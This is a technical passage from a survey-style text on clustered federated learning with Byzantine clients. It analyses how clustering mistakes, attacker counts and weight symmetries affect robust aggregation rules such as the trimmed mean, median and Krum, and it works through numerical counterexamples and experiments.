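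The fourth power of $\Delta$ can overstate how much data a client needs. The proof treats each loss separately, but a client evaluates all the models on the same examples, so much of the sampling error is common to their losses and cancels when the client compares them. In one-dimensional mean estimation with exact models, a client picks the wrong model only if the average of its data is off by at least $\Delta/2$. If the client has $n$ examples with variance $s^2$, the probability of this is at most $4s^2/(n\Delta^2)$ by Chebyshev's inequality, so halving the separation requires only four times the data to keep the same bound.

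The bound also falls slowly with $n$ because it assumes nothing about the loss beyond a finite variance. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Ghosh and colleagues prove a much smaller bound, of order

$$K\exp\!\left(-c\,n\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2+\sigma^2}\right)^2\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant.

Chebyshev's inequality applies only if the models do not depend on the examples used to evaluate them. The proof therefore splits each client's data into $2T$ parts for $T$ rounds, using one part per round to choose a model and another to compute the gradient. Over ten rounds, a client with 1,000 examples has only 50 for each choice. Practical versions reuse all the data every round, which the theorem does not cover.

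### Starting models that never separate

Bad initial models can leave IFCA with only one useful model. Suppose the two clients above receive the models 6 and 30. Both pick 6, and training moves it to 7, the average of all their data. Each client's loss is then 26 with the first model and over 300 with the second, so neither switches and the model at 30 receives no updates.

Sinha and Chatterjee (2026), in *The Dynamics of Collapse and Recovery in Clustered Federated Learning*, proved a general version for two groups with linear models and exact losses. The groups separate permanently if the two models' starting distances from their own optima add up to less than $\Delta$. One model never gets any clients if, for both groups, its starting loss is higher than the other model's and higher than that of the pooled optimum, the best single model for everyone. In simulations without attackers and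 with random starting pairs, failures became more common as the starting models were spread more widely, and at the widest spread more than 80% of runs had not recovered after 200 rounds.

*Motley* (2022), a benchmark of personalised federated learning, found the same collapse when it trained HypCluster from randomly initialised models on EMNIST, another handwriting dataset. Starting from models trained by ordinary federated averaging helped, but *Communication-Efficient Clustered Federated Learning in Non-IID Wireless Networks* (2026) still treats the problem as open.

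Restarting from different random initializations can help. In the IFCA paper's linear simulations, a trial counted as a success if any of ten random starts came close to the true parameters. A real server doesn't know the true parameters, so it would have to choose among runs using the losses that clients report, and Byzantine clients can report false ones.

*An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* does not require a good starting point or a known $K$. Its algorithm first groups local models by distance, then repeatedly trains a model for each group with a trimmed mean and reassigns clients to the closest group. The trimming limits the damage from misplaced clients until the algorithm can move them. In exchange, the proven error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, whereas IFCA's shrinks as $1/n$ when there are more clients than examples per client.

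### Byzantine clients that choose their own group

Tao, Yang and Kulkarni keep IFCA's loop but replace the average within each group with the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean of the gradients. A Byzantine client can report any model as its choice and send any vector with it. The server cannot check the choice because it sees the number of the chosen model but not the client's data or losses. An attacker can even join a different group every round. The clustering therefore does not isolate attackers, and only the median or trimmed mean protects against them. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the server its own trusted dataset.

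Like the three-stage algorithm's proofs, this one lets all $\alpha m$ Byzantine clients join the smallest cluster. Let $p$ be that cluster's share of all $m$ clients. If each honest client picks the right model with probability above one half, the group should contain at least $pm/2$ correctly placed clients on average. The proof halves this again to get a figure that holds with high probability, $pm/4$. The expected number of misplaced honest clients in the group is at most $qm$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the actual number is at most $qm/\delta$. The effective Byzantine fraction then satisfies

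$$\tilde\alpha\;\le\;\frac{qm/\delta+\alpha m}{pm/4}=\frac{4q}{\delta p}+\frac{4\alpha}{p}$$

A trimmed mean with trimming level $\beta$ needs $\tilde\alpha\le\beta<\frac12$. If honest clients almost never choose wrongly, this becomes

$$\frac{4\alpha}{p}\le\beta<\frac12$$

so $\alpha$ must be below $p/8$. With $K$ equal clusters, $p=(1-\alpha)/K$ and the limit is $\alpha<1/(8K+1)$. For ten clusters this is $1/81$, or about 1.2%. The earlier limit for perfect clustering, $1/(K+1)$, would allow up to 9.1%. The gap comes from the factor of 4, which is far too cautious when nearly all honest clients choose correctly.

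Tao and colleagues call the term with $q$ negligible because they assume each client has enough data, but that depends on the constants in the assumption. With ten equal clusters and $\delta=0.05$, the term is about $800q$. Even without attackers, an honest client's chance of landing in a given wrong group would have to be below 1 in 1,600. (The probability $\delta$ also covers only one group in one round, so a guarantee for a whole run needs a smaller $\delta$ and more data.)

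Their own experiments do not satisfy the condition. All of them used $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, with 38 honest clients in each cluster.

| Clusters | Clients | Byzantine clients | $4\alpha/p$, which must be at most $\beta=0.05$ | Highest $\alpha$ the condition allows for any $\beta$ | Byzantine share if all join one group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 4 | 0.42 | 5.9% | 10% |
| 5 | 200 | 10 | 1.05 | 2.4% | 21% |
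| 10 | 400 | 20 | 2.11 | 1.2% | 34% |
| 15 | 600 | 30 | 3.16 | 0.8% | 44% |

With two clusters, a trimming level between 0.42 and 0.5 would have satisfied the condition, but with five or more, no level would have. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the algorithm can work when it isn't met, as it did here. But if the attackers had all joined one cluster, trimming 5% at each end would have left some of them in the average in every setting. In the simulations, they picked the model with the lowest loss on their own synthetic data, which probably spread them across clusters.

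The median has a similar condition with an extra term for sampling error. Even with its logarithmic factor set to 1, that term requires more than $16d$ clients in the smallest cluster, where $d$ is the number of parameters. The smallest model in the experiments had 20 parameters, so each cluster would need more than 320 clients.

When the trimmed mean's conditions hold, each final model $\tilde w_j$ satisfies

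$$\|\tilde w_j-w_j^*\|\le\tilde O\left(\frac{\beta d}{\sqrt n}+\frac{d}{\sqrt{pmn}}\right)$$

With $\beta$ set close to $4\alpha/p$, this bound is of the same order as the three-stage algorithm's when that algorithm clusters perfectly. The median needs weaker assumptions about the gradients' tails, and its bound has $\sqrt d$ instead of $d$ in the second term, although the gradients' variance may itself grow with $d$. The attackers' contribution is $\alpha/\sqrt n$ in the theorem but $\alpha/(p\sqrt n)$ in the proof, which is ten times larger for ten equal clusters.

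### Clustering once or every round

The three-stage algorithm never revises its groups, whereas IFCA's clients choose a group again in each round. As the models improve, the gap between a client's loss on the right group's model and its loss on the others widens, and a client that chose the wrong group because the early models were poor can switch.

Regrouping does not correct every mistake. Even with perfect models, the guaranteed gap only doubles, from $\lambda\Delta^2/4$ to $\lambda\Delta^2/2$, which cuts the bound on the probability of a wrong choice to a quarter of its previous value. A client whose few examples resemble another cluster's data may keep choosing the wrong model, since in practice it compares the models on the same examples every round.

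Tao and colleagues compared the two approaches on linear regressions with 100 examples per client. They varied the number of clusters from 2 to 15 and the number of coefficients from 20 to 500, with 50 trials per setting. They scaled honest clusters' true coefficient vectors to length 1 and the attackers' to length 3. The attackers also computed their gradients at three times the current model, to make them outliers. With 5 and 10 clusters, the three-stage algorithm had the lowest error at 20 and 50 coefficients but the highest when there were many coefficients. IFCA with plain averaging generally did worse than the robust versions, and every method got worse as the number of clusters grew.

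A shortage of data per client probably explains much of the three-stage algorithm's failure in high dimensions, which they blame on trimmed k-means. With noise of variance 0.2, a client's local minimiser is typically off by about 0.2 at 20 coefficients and 0.45 at 50, so the honest clusters, which are about 1 apart, remain distinguishable. At 100 coefficients there are as many unknowns as examples, and the estimate is extremely noisy. With more than 100, the client has no unique minimiser to send.

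Choosing by loss is easier because a client only has to rank a few averages. If the server's models are close to the truth, the right one has an average loss of about 0.2 and a wrong one about 1.2. Over 100 examples, the sampling error is about 0.17 for the wrong model and much smaller for the right one, whatever the number of coefficients. The server then fits each model to the pooled data of 38 honest clients, or 3,800 examples, which is enough for 500 coefficients. In this comparison, choosing by loss works better when clients have fewer examples than parameters, as they usually do with large models, but the comparison doesn't include a coordinated attack on one group.

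The theorem for the loss-based method also covers some data that the theorem for trimmed k-means excludes. Suppose each client estimates the mean of Poisson-distributed counts, such as messages received per hour. The local minimiser is the client's average count, which is not sub-Gaussian because very large counts are more likely under a Poisson distribution than under a bell curve. The loss-based proof requires only a finite variance for the choice of model and a weaker limit on the gradients' tails for the trimmed mean. Poisson data satisfy both conditions.

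This difference matters less in practice. The sum of 100 counts with mean 5 follows a Poisson distribution with mean 500, which is very close to a normal distribution except in the extreme tail. The example therefore shows a gap in the earlier theorem, and trimmed k-means may still work well on such data.

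## How a clustering mistake becomes a detection mistake

A filter that works inside a group compares each client with the group's other members. If the clustering puts the wrong clients together, the filter can remove honest clients or keep Byzantine ones even when it works as designed. Proofs bound the damage from misplaced honest clients and from a wrong guess at the number of attackers. The effects of merging and splitting groups can mostly be worked out with simple arithmetic, and most of the measurements come from robust rules used without clustering.

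### Honest clients in the wrong group

A misplaced honest client and an attacker can look the same to a robust rule, since both send vectors unlike the rest of the group. Ghosh and colleagues therefore count them together. Let $M$ be the number of honest clients in a cluster and $m$ the number of all clients, and suppose all $\alpha m$ Byzantine clients join this cluster's group. If a fraction $\rho$ of the honest clients leave for other groups and as many from other clusters take their place, the effective Byzantine fraction is

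$$\tilde\alpha=\frac{\rho M+\alpha m}{M+\alpha m}$$

Suppose there are 100 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, and the honest clients form five clusters of 18. If all 10 attackers land in one cluster and there are no clustering mistakes, $\tilde\alpha$ is $10/28=0.357$. It rises to 0.486 at $\rho=0.2$ and reaches one half at $\rho=4/18\approx0.222$, or four swapped clients. The theorem requires $\tilde\alpha$ to be below one half, so its guarantee holds with three swapped clients but not with four. The model may still be fine with four, because if the attackers are spread evenly, two to a cluster, the fraction is only $6/20=0.3$.

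Below the limit, clustering mistakes still reduce accuracy. The error bound exceeds the oracle's by $\frac{\rho M}{M+\alpha m}\cdot\frac{d}{\sqrt n}$, up to constants and logarithms. In the example, $\rho=0.2$ makes the attackers' term in the bound 36% larger. This is a proved upper bound, so the real error may grow less. In simulations, Ghosh and colleagues found that poor clustering went with worse models, but they didn't count how many honest clients a filter would have flagged.

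The formula works only if $\rho$ limits arrivals as well as departures. Ghosh and colleagues define it as the larger of two fractions: the share of a cluster's honest clients that end up in other groups, and the share of a group's honest members that came from other clusters. Suppose $\rho$ limited only departures, each of the five clusters lost four clients, and the 16 from the first four clusters all landed in the fifth group. That group would then have 14 clients of its own, 16 misplaced ones and 10 attackers, so $\tilde\alpha$ would be $26/40=0.65$.

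A one-dimensional example shows how a clustering mistake affects a filter. Five honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and two Byzantine clients send 5. Trimming two values from each end leaves an average of 1.03. If two honest clients from another cluster join and both send 3, the trimming still removes the 5s, but the 3s remain and the average rises to 1.82. As in the convergence condition of *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning*, misplaced and Byzantine clients count toward the same trimming limit.

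Suppose the server also flags every client more than 1.5 from the median. Before the clustering mistake, it flags only the two attackers. Afterwards the median is 1.1, and the server also flags the two honest clients at 3, so half of the clients it flags are honest. With a threshold of 2, it would no longer flag them, but it would also miss an attacker that sends 3 instead of 5.

The misplaced clients can do only limited damage to the trimmed mean. As long as the trimming covers the real attackers, every surviving value lies between two honest ones, so an attacker gains nothing by sending 5,000 instead of 5. The average can move towards the misplaced clients' own cluster but not past it.

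### Merged groups and split groups

Suppose the server merges the cluster around 1 with an honest cluster of four clients that all send 3. The median is again 1.1, and the same rule flags all four although nobody is attacking. The server would receive the same nine numbers if two of the 3s came from misplaced honest clients and two from attackers, so no filter that uses only these values can classify every client correctly in both cases.

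Splitting a cluster can give attackers a majority even though every honest client is still among clients with similar data. If the server splits a cluster of 18 honest clients into two groups of nine and the ten attackers join one of them, the effective Byzantine fraction in that group is $10/19=0.53$. The sampling error also rises by about 41%, because each half trains on half the data.

Methods with a fixed number of groups often make both mistakes at once, since splitting one cluster leaves fewer groups for the others. The algorithm in *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* doesn't fix the number of groups and can repair a split by merging groups whose models are close.

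Small groups also rule out some filters. Krum needs at least five clients to withstand one attacker, so 20 clients can use it together but not when split into five groups of four. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested robust rules on federations of four and six hospitals, without clustering. With four hospitals and one assumed attacker, the trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest values and averages the middle two, which gives the median.

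Weighting clients by their amount of data brings another danger. In a federation of six dermatology centres, one held 53.4% of the training images, so a median weighted by data returned that centre's update and ignored the other five. When that centre was the attacker, most attacks reduced accuracy to near chance. One attacker among six clients is a small minority by headcount, so a server that weights by data also has to check each client's share of the data. Splitting clients into smaller groups makes it easier for one of them to hold most of a group's data.

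### Honest groups that the server discards

Some defences reject whole groups of clients, for example by keeping only the largest group. If the rejected clients are honest, the server loses all the information in their updates about their kind of data.

Bao and He give a condition for avoiding this when clients differ in their labels. In the simplest case, each client holds one class, and every class needs more honest clients than there are attackers. The condition fails with ten attackers and ten classes of nine honest clients each. Bao and He's method first finds the 90 clients out of 100 that best fit a common pattern. The 81 honest clients from nine classes and nine of the attackers also make 90, so the attackers can take the place of the tenth class's honest clients. Bao and He note that the resulting error has no upper limit.

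A minimum group size can have a similar effect. *An Improved Algorithm for Clustered Federated Learning* deletes groups below a set size and moves their clients to the nearest surviving group. If no surviving group represents a client's true cluster, that client is an outlier in whichever group it joins. The theory avoids this by assuming that the minimum is no larger than the smallest true cluster, but a real server would have to guess that cluster's size. In the experiments, the minimum was two.

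When a server can only accept or reject a group as a whole, one attacker can cause every honest member to lose its influence. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021) reduces this risk by forming groups at random and redrawing them several times, so an honest client loses its influence only if it shares a group with an attacker every time. One of its experiments used 60 clients in groups of three. With six attackers, an honest client has a 19% chance of sharing a group with at least one of them. If the server draws the groups ten times, the chance that this happens in every draw is below one in ten million. Clustering by similarity lacks this protection because a client with unusual data may be grouped with attackers repeatedly.

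Honest clients can also lose their influence when nobody attacks. Malkani ran Multi-Krum, which averages the updates that Krum ranks best, on the six dermatology centres and configured it for one attacker. All six centres were honest, but the rule has to leave one out, and it effectively excluded a centre with 9.7% of the images. Balanced accuracy, which gives every diagnosis equal weight, fell only from 49.6% with plain averaging to 48.0%, but at the worst-served centre it fell from 43.8% to 36.8%.

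Robust rules can reduce the influence of large clients as well as small ones. In Malkani's heart-disease data, every valid robust rule gave less weight to the smallest hospital, which had 30 training patients. In the dermatology and breast-cancer data, larger institutions tended to send the more distant updates, and the median and similar rules gave them less weight. Minority groups of people are at risk because their data are rare. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues showing that classical robust methods can filter out honest clients for this reason.

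### Byzantine clients in a small group

When Byzantine clients are the majority in a small group, which attackers may arrange deliberately, the filter removes honest clients and keeps attackers. Suppose three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and four attackers send 5. The median is 5, so a rule that flags any client more than 1.5 away from the median flags all three honest clients and none of the attackers.

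The proofs exclude this case by limiting the total number of attackers relative to the smallest cluster.

### Guessing the number of attackers

Rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean need an estimate of the number of Byzantine clients. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) analyses what happens when the server assumes that $\hat f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine but the true number is $f$.

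If $\hat f$ is too low, they prove that the error can be arbitrarily large and that training can diverge. The trimmed mean shows why, since any attackers left over after the trimming can send values as extreme as they like. If $\hat f$ is high enough, the best possible guarantee on the squared error, relative to the spread of the honest clients, is of order

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}$$

which grows with $\hat f$.

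This error comes from honest minorities. Suppose $\hat f$ honest clients send −1 and everyone else sends 0, including the attackers, who behave honestly. A rule that can withstand any $\hat f$ attackers has to return 0, because the clients at −1 might be the attackers. The minority therefore has no effect on the result, even though nobody has attacked. Write $p=\hat f/(n-f)$ for the minority's share of the honest clients. The true honest average is $-p$, so the squared error is $p^2$. The honest clients' variance is $p(1-p)$, and dividing the squared error by this variance gives $p/(1-p)$, which is the expression above.

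Clustering makes the guess harder because the server needs a number for each group. Even if it knows that ten of 100 clients are attackers, it doesn't know how many are in a particular group. In a group of 18 honest clients and two attackers, the expression is 0.125 if the server correctly assumes two attackers. If it assumes nine, the most any rule can allow for among 20 clients, the expression is 1, eight times as large.

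When clients are placed in the wrong cluster, the server can trim too few values even if it counts the attackers correctly. In the trimming example, the server used the correct count of two attackers, but four of the nine values did not belong to the cluster. To remove all four, it would have to trim four values from each end, leaving only the median of 1.1. Merging groups also increases the spread of the honest clients, which multiplies the whole bound.

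Chen and colleagues also measured the trade-off, using a trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, no clustering, and attackers that sent random noise. The table shows accuracy in per cent; random guessing would score 10%.

| Attackers assumed | No attackers, strong label skew | No attackers, mild skew | Four attackers, strong skew | Four attackers, mild skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.61 | 80.24 | 10.01 | 10.01 |
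| 3 | 51.87 | 78.28 | 11.46 | 25.70 |
| 4 | 48.47 | 77.93 | 54.58 | 75.80 |
| 7 | 43.38 | 77.87 | 43.69 | 74.02 |

Assuming three attackers when there were four ruined the model. Assuming seven lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points when the data was strongly skewed, but by less than two when the skew was mild. Overestimating the number of attackers should therefore do little harm after good clustering, because clients in the same group have similar data. It does much more harm if the clustering has merged groups that differ.

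### False positives and false negatives

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) defines the false positive rate as the share of honest clients that the server flags as malicious, and the false negative rate as the share of malicious clients that it misses. In the example with two misplaced clients at 3, the false positive rate is 2/7 and the false negative rate is 0. In the small group with four attackers, both rates are 100%.

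Much of the harm from a false positive falls on the excluded client and the people whose data it holds. Malkani measured this by leaving out one honest hospital at a time and testing the resulting model on that hospital's own patients. The largest losses were 34.4 percentage points of accuracy for heart disease and 42.0 points of balanced accuracy in dermatology. Exclusion also harms the other members. Without the largest dermatology centre, the overall score under unweighted averaging fell by 10.6 points.

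*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that the client also suffers a damaged reputation, missed payments and exclusion from later projects, but it doesn't measure these harms. Permanent removal makes them worse, because an honest client can't recover from being wrongly flagged even once.

A false negative harms everyone who uses the group's model. Separate models can confine the damage to that group, provided the groups don't share parameters. An honest client that is in the wrong group but not flagged by the filter is neither a false positive nor a false negative, but it still trains and receives a model meant for other data.

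Removing a real attacker can also reduce accuracy, because the server loses the honest data that client could have contributed. When the largest dermatology centre attacked, accuracy under the unweighted median fell by 11.3 points. Malkani attributes 7.5 of those points to the missing data and 3.8 to the attack. An engineer who saw only the total might blame the filter for the 7.5 points, which no filter could have prevented.

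An average false positive rate can conceal the loss of an entire minority. If five of 90 honest clients hold a rare kind of data and the server flags all five, the overall rate is only 5.6%. Measuring the rate among the clients most at risk is more informative. *FUSE* (2026) does this for a training scheme that enlarges the updates of high-loss clients so that the model serves them better, which can make those updates resemble an attacker's. The defence, which uses a small trusted dataset, rejected between 0 and 9.7% of the honest high-loss submissions. It does not cluster clients, so these figures do not show how many false positives clustering mistakes cause. Wang and colleagues measured false positives for BoBa, which does use clustering.

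## Counterexamples in which losses and weights misrepresent a client's data

Even a good clustering algorithm can group the wrong clients together if the losses or weights it uses do not reflect their data. Two clients can have the same loss despite having different data, or send very different weights despite having the same data. Many of the counterexamples are small enough to check by hand.

### Equal losses from different data

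Suppose a model is a single number $w$ and the loss is squared error. A client whose data have mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$ then has a loss of $(w-\mu)^2+s^2$. At $w=0$, the loss is 0.25 for a client whose examples all equal 0.5, for one whose examples all equal −0.5, and for one with half its examples at each value. The best models for these clients are 0.5, −0.5 and 0 respectively, but a server that clusters clients by their loss at $w=0$ will put them together.

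Losses on several models contain more information. The difference between a client's losses on models $w_1$ and $w_2$ is

$$(w_1-w_2)(w_1+w_2-2\mu)$$

which does not depend on the variance, so two losses are enough to find $\mu$. With $d$ parameters, the same calculation needs $d+1$ models, far more than a server keeps.

On real images, the losses can be too similar to separate the clients. *Comparative Evaluation of Clustered Federated Learning Methods* (2024) created three groups of clients by thinning the lines in some images, thickening them in others and leaving the rest unchanged. On MNIST and on KMNIST, a dataset of Japanese characters, loss-based clustering put every client in one group. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, it scored 0.56 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means perfect clustering and 0 is the expected score for random grouping. A weight-based method scored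 1 on the same dataset. The paper suggests that the three kinds of image were so alike that the losses mainly reflected the random initial grouping.

*A Robust Clustered Federated Learning Approach for Non-IID Data with Quantity Skew* (2025) reports that when clients hold unequal amounts of data, even those with different kinds of data can have low losses on each other's models, which can cause IFCA to group them incorrectly. Weight-based clustering was generally more reliable in that setting, although its advantage was smaller for convolutional networks trained with data augmentation.

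### Two clients that IFCA never separates

In IFCA, each client joins the model with the lowest loss on its data. Werner and colleagues constructed an example in which this never separates two clients. The clients' losses are

$$f_1(x)=(x+0.5)^2,\qquad f_2(x)=(x-0.5)^2$$

so their best models are −0.5 and 0.5. The server's two models start at −1.5 and 0. The first client's losses on them are 1 and 0.25, the second client's are 4 and 0.25, and both clients pick the model at 0. Their gradients there are +1 and −1, which average to zero, so the model does not move. The model at −1.5 has no clients and does not move either, and every later round repeats the first. Taking several local steps before averaging makes no difference, because the clients move equally far in opposite directions. HypCluster fails in the same way.

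Clustering can fail even without exact cancellation. In the earlier example with models at 6 and 30, the shared model moved, but the clients never separated. The IFCA theorem does not cover the starting models that Werner and colleagues chose, because for these losses it requires each model to start within 0.25 of its cluster's optimum.

The clients in this example can be told apart by their losses on the unused model, which are 1 and 4, or by their gradients at 0, which have opposite signs. IFCA uses neither because it groups clients only by which model has the lowest loss.

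### Gradients taken at different models

Clustering gradients would separate those two clients, but only if both clients compute their gradients at the same model. Werner and colleagues invented an algorithm, Myopic-Clustering, to show what can go wrong otherwise. Each client computes a gradient at its own current model and sends it to the server. The server clusters the gradients, and each client takes a step using its cluster's average.

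Their example has three clients and two clusters. With a learning rate of 0.5, the losses are

$$f_1(x)=\tfrac13x^2,\qquad f_3(x)=(x-2)^2$$

$$f_2(x)=\begin{cases}(x-1)^2+1 & \text{if } x\ge 1\\ 4(x-1)^3+3(x-1)^4+1 & \text{if } x<1\end{cases}$$

Clients 1 and 2 belong in the same cluster because both have their lowest loss at 0. Client 3 has its lowest loss at 2. Client 2's loss also has a saddle point at 1, where the curve is flat but not at a minimum. All three clients start at 1.5.

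| Client | Gradient at 1.5 | Model after one step | Gradient at its own model | Gradient at client 2's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The first grouping is correct. After one step, client 2 is at its saddle point and client 3 is at its optimum, so both send a gradient of 0 and the server groups them together. Their average gradient is also 0, so client 2 never leaves its saddle point. If it had stayed with client 1, their average gradient of 0.33 would have moved it past the saddle point to 0.83, where its loss slopes down to the optimum.

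Client 1 meanwhile approaches 0, where its gradient also vanishes. All three clients then send gradients near zero and look like one cluster. This would happen even if the server had grouped them correctly throughout, because a client's gradient is zero at its own optimum, regardless of its data. *CADIS* (2023) reports a related effect. It compares clients using the second-to-last layer of their networks, and the similarity of every pair quickly approached 1 during training.

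### A split that the algorithm never undoes

*Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) avoids vanishing gradients by training one joint model on all clients before comparing them. When training converges, the clients' gradients average to zero, but the individual gradients need not be zero. If there are two data distributions, the two groups' gradients must cancel, so they point in opposite directions. The cosine similarity between clients' gradients is then 1 within a group and −1 between groups, assuming each client has enough data. The server splits the clients into these groups and repeats the procedure within each.

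Werner and colleagues give an example in which noise causes a permanent mistake. Client 1's gradient is $x$ and client 2's is $x-\frac12$. Client 3's is $x$ or $x-1$ with equal probability, which averages to client 2's gradient, so clients 2 and 3 belong together. The average of all three expected gradients is zero at $x=\frac13$. At that point, client 1 sends $\frac13$ and client 2 sends $-\frac16$. Half the time client 3 also sends $\frac13$, and the server groups client 3 with client 1. The paper gives $x=\frac14$ instead of $\frac13$ and a slightly different wrong split, but its conclusion holds.

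Clients 2 and 3 can never rejoin, because the algorithm only divides groups further. Client 3 will either end up alone after another split or share with client 1 a model that settles at $\frac14$ instead of client 3's optimum of $\frac12$. Averaging 10 independent gradients from client 3 before splitting lowers the probability of the mistaken split from 50% to 17%, and averaging 100 lowers it to below 0.1%.

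### Comparing all clients at the same model

Werner and colleagues propose Federated-Clustering as a remedy. It compares clients' gradients at the same model and repeats the comparison every round. Each client sends its current model to all the others, which compute their gradients at that model and send them back. The client then averages the gradients that resemble its own. In the three-client example, client 2 receives the gradients in the table's last column. Client 1's gradient is closer to client 2's than client 3's is, so client 2 groups itself with client 1 and leaves the saddle point.

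The averaging step, Threshold-Clustering, limits how much distant gradients can affect the result. The client starts with its own gradient as an estimate $v$ of the cluster's centre. It replaces every gradient farther than $\tau$ from $v$ with $v$, leaves the rest unchanged, and averages them all to get a new estimate, then repeats the procedure.

Suppose six clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 5, 5 and 50, the radius is 1, and the estimate starts at 0.9. The last three values fall outside the radius and count as 0.9, so the 50 has no influence. The new estimate is 0.95, and further rounds bring it to 1.0. If the attacker sends 1.9 instead of 50, just within the radius, the estimate settles at 1.225.

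Since a client starts from its own gradient, it does not need the carefully chosen starting centres that trimmed k-means and IFCA need. But the method requires a lot of communication, with 9,900 model transfers and 9,900 gradient transfers per round for 100 clients. Clients also see each other's models and gradients, which weakens privacy.

Momentum-Clustering, a less resource-intensive version, has each client send the server a running average of its gradients. Each client again computes these gradients on its own model, and the proof assumes that the averages of different clusters stay a distance $\Delta$ apart in every round. That assumption is hard to maintain near convergence, when all the gradients approach zero.

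### The error bound

Werner and colleagues prove that Threshold-Clustering estimates the true centre $\mu$ of a cluster with an error of

$$\mathbb E\|v-\mu\|^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^3}{\Delta}+\beta\sigma\Delta$$

where $\lesssim$ hides constant factors, $n$ is the number of clients in the cluster and $\beta$ is the Byzantine share of all clients. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a whole gradient, not of one coordinate. The separation $\Delta$ must be at least of order $\sigma N/n$ for $N$ clients in total, and $\beta$ at most of order $n/N$.

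The first term is the sampling error that would remain if the client's cluster were known. The second is the error added by having to find the cluster, and the third is the error added by attackers at the edge of the ball. The squared radius is of order $\sigma\Delta$ for a cluster with a fixed share of the clients, so it grows with the separation. The table shows the three terms for $\sigma=1$, $n=50$ and $\beta=1\%$, ignoring constants.

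| Separation $\Delta$ | Sampling error | Cost of clustering | Byzantine term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.03 |

Clusters that are further apart are easier to distinguish, but the wider ball also gives attackers more room. The client can avoid most of this harm by choosing a smaller radius. The theorem only needs $\Delta$ to be a lower limit on the separation, so clusters 100 apart also satisfy it with $\Delta=10$, which gives a bound of 0.22. If the theorem's conditions allow it, the best choice is $\Delta=\sigma/\sqrt\beta$, which makes the last two terms add up to $2\sigma^2\sqrt\beta$.

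The paper also proves a lower bound. For any algorithm, there are two distributions at least $\Delta$ apart for which the squared error is at least of order

$$\frac{\sigma^4}{\Delta^2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding clients reduces the second term but not the first, which remains even if no client is Byzantine. The first term arises because a fraction $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ of a cluster's vectors can lie a distance $\Delta$ from the rest, in the middle of another cluster, while the variance is still about $\sigma^2$. No algorithm can tell which cluster those vectors belong to, and including or excluding them moves the centre by $\sigma^2/\Delta$, whose square is the first term. The lower bound does not show whether a better algorithm could reduce the Byzantine term.

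In tests on MNIST with four clusters of 75 clients, Federated-Clustering reached 75.4% accuracy when the clusters differed in image rotation and 77.0% when they differed in labels. Clients training alone reached 71.3% and 75.2%, and training with known clusters reached 84.7% and 85.1%, so grouping mistakes probably lowered accuracy by several points. IFCA reached only 54.6% on the rotated digits, far below the result in its own paper, so the comparison evidently depends on the setup.

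Werner and colleagues also added 200 Byzantine clients to 200 honest ones. The attackers sent either very large gradients or gradients with the sign reversed. Federated-Clustering still reached high accuracy, while plain averaging failed. Very large gradients are easy to resist because they fall outside the ball. Nobody tested the worst attack according to the proof, which uses gradients just inside the ball.

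### Hidden units in a different order

Many methods cluster clients by their trained weights instead of their gradients. *Opinion Dynamics-based Coalition Formation for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous IoT Systems* (2026) explains that clients with similar data tend to train similar weights, which the server already receives. However, neural networks with very different weights may compute the same function, so clients with similar data can still have very different weights.

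Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units:

$$y=v_1\max(0,w_1x)+v_2\max(0,w_2x)$$

Let $(w_1,w_2,v_1,v_2)=(1,-1,2,3)$. The output is $2x$ for positive $x$ and $-3x$ for negative $x$. Swapping the two hidden units gives $(-1,1,3,2)$, which produces the same output for every input and therefore has the same loss on every dataset. The two parameter vectors are 3.16 apart, not much less than their length of 3.87, and their cosine similarity is 0.67. A method that clusters weights could therefore separate two clients that have the same data and learned the same function.

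Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning with Position-Aware Neurons*, write the general rule for one hidden layer as

$$v^\top f(Wx+b)=(\Pi v)^\top f(\Pi Wx+\Pi b)$$

where $f$ acts on each unit separately and $\Pi$ is a matrix that reorders the units. A layer of ten units has about 3.6 million possible orders.

Reordering also affects averaging. The average of the two networks above is $(0,0,2.5,2.5)$, which outputs zero for every input. A Byzantine client could therefore damage the average by sending a reordered copy of an honest model, which would pass any test based on its loss. Its weights would reveal the reordering, so a weight-based check works better here than a loss-based one.

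### What a shared starting model fixes

When clients start a round from the same global model, each hidden unit starts with the same role in every client, and brief training rarely swaps the roles of two units. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of MNIST models on different small datasets. Averaging two models that had started from different random weights gave a bad model, but averaging two that had started from the same weights gave a much lower loss on the full training set than either model alone.

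*Efficient Decentralized Deep Learning by Dynamic Model Averaging* (2018) added increasing amounts of noise to a shared starting point to give the models different initial weights. Small differences did no harm, but beyond a certain level the models ended up too far apart for averaging to work. Long periods of local training between averages also pushed the models further apart.

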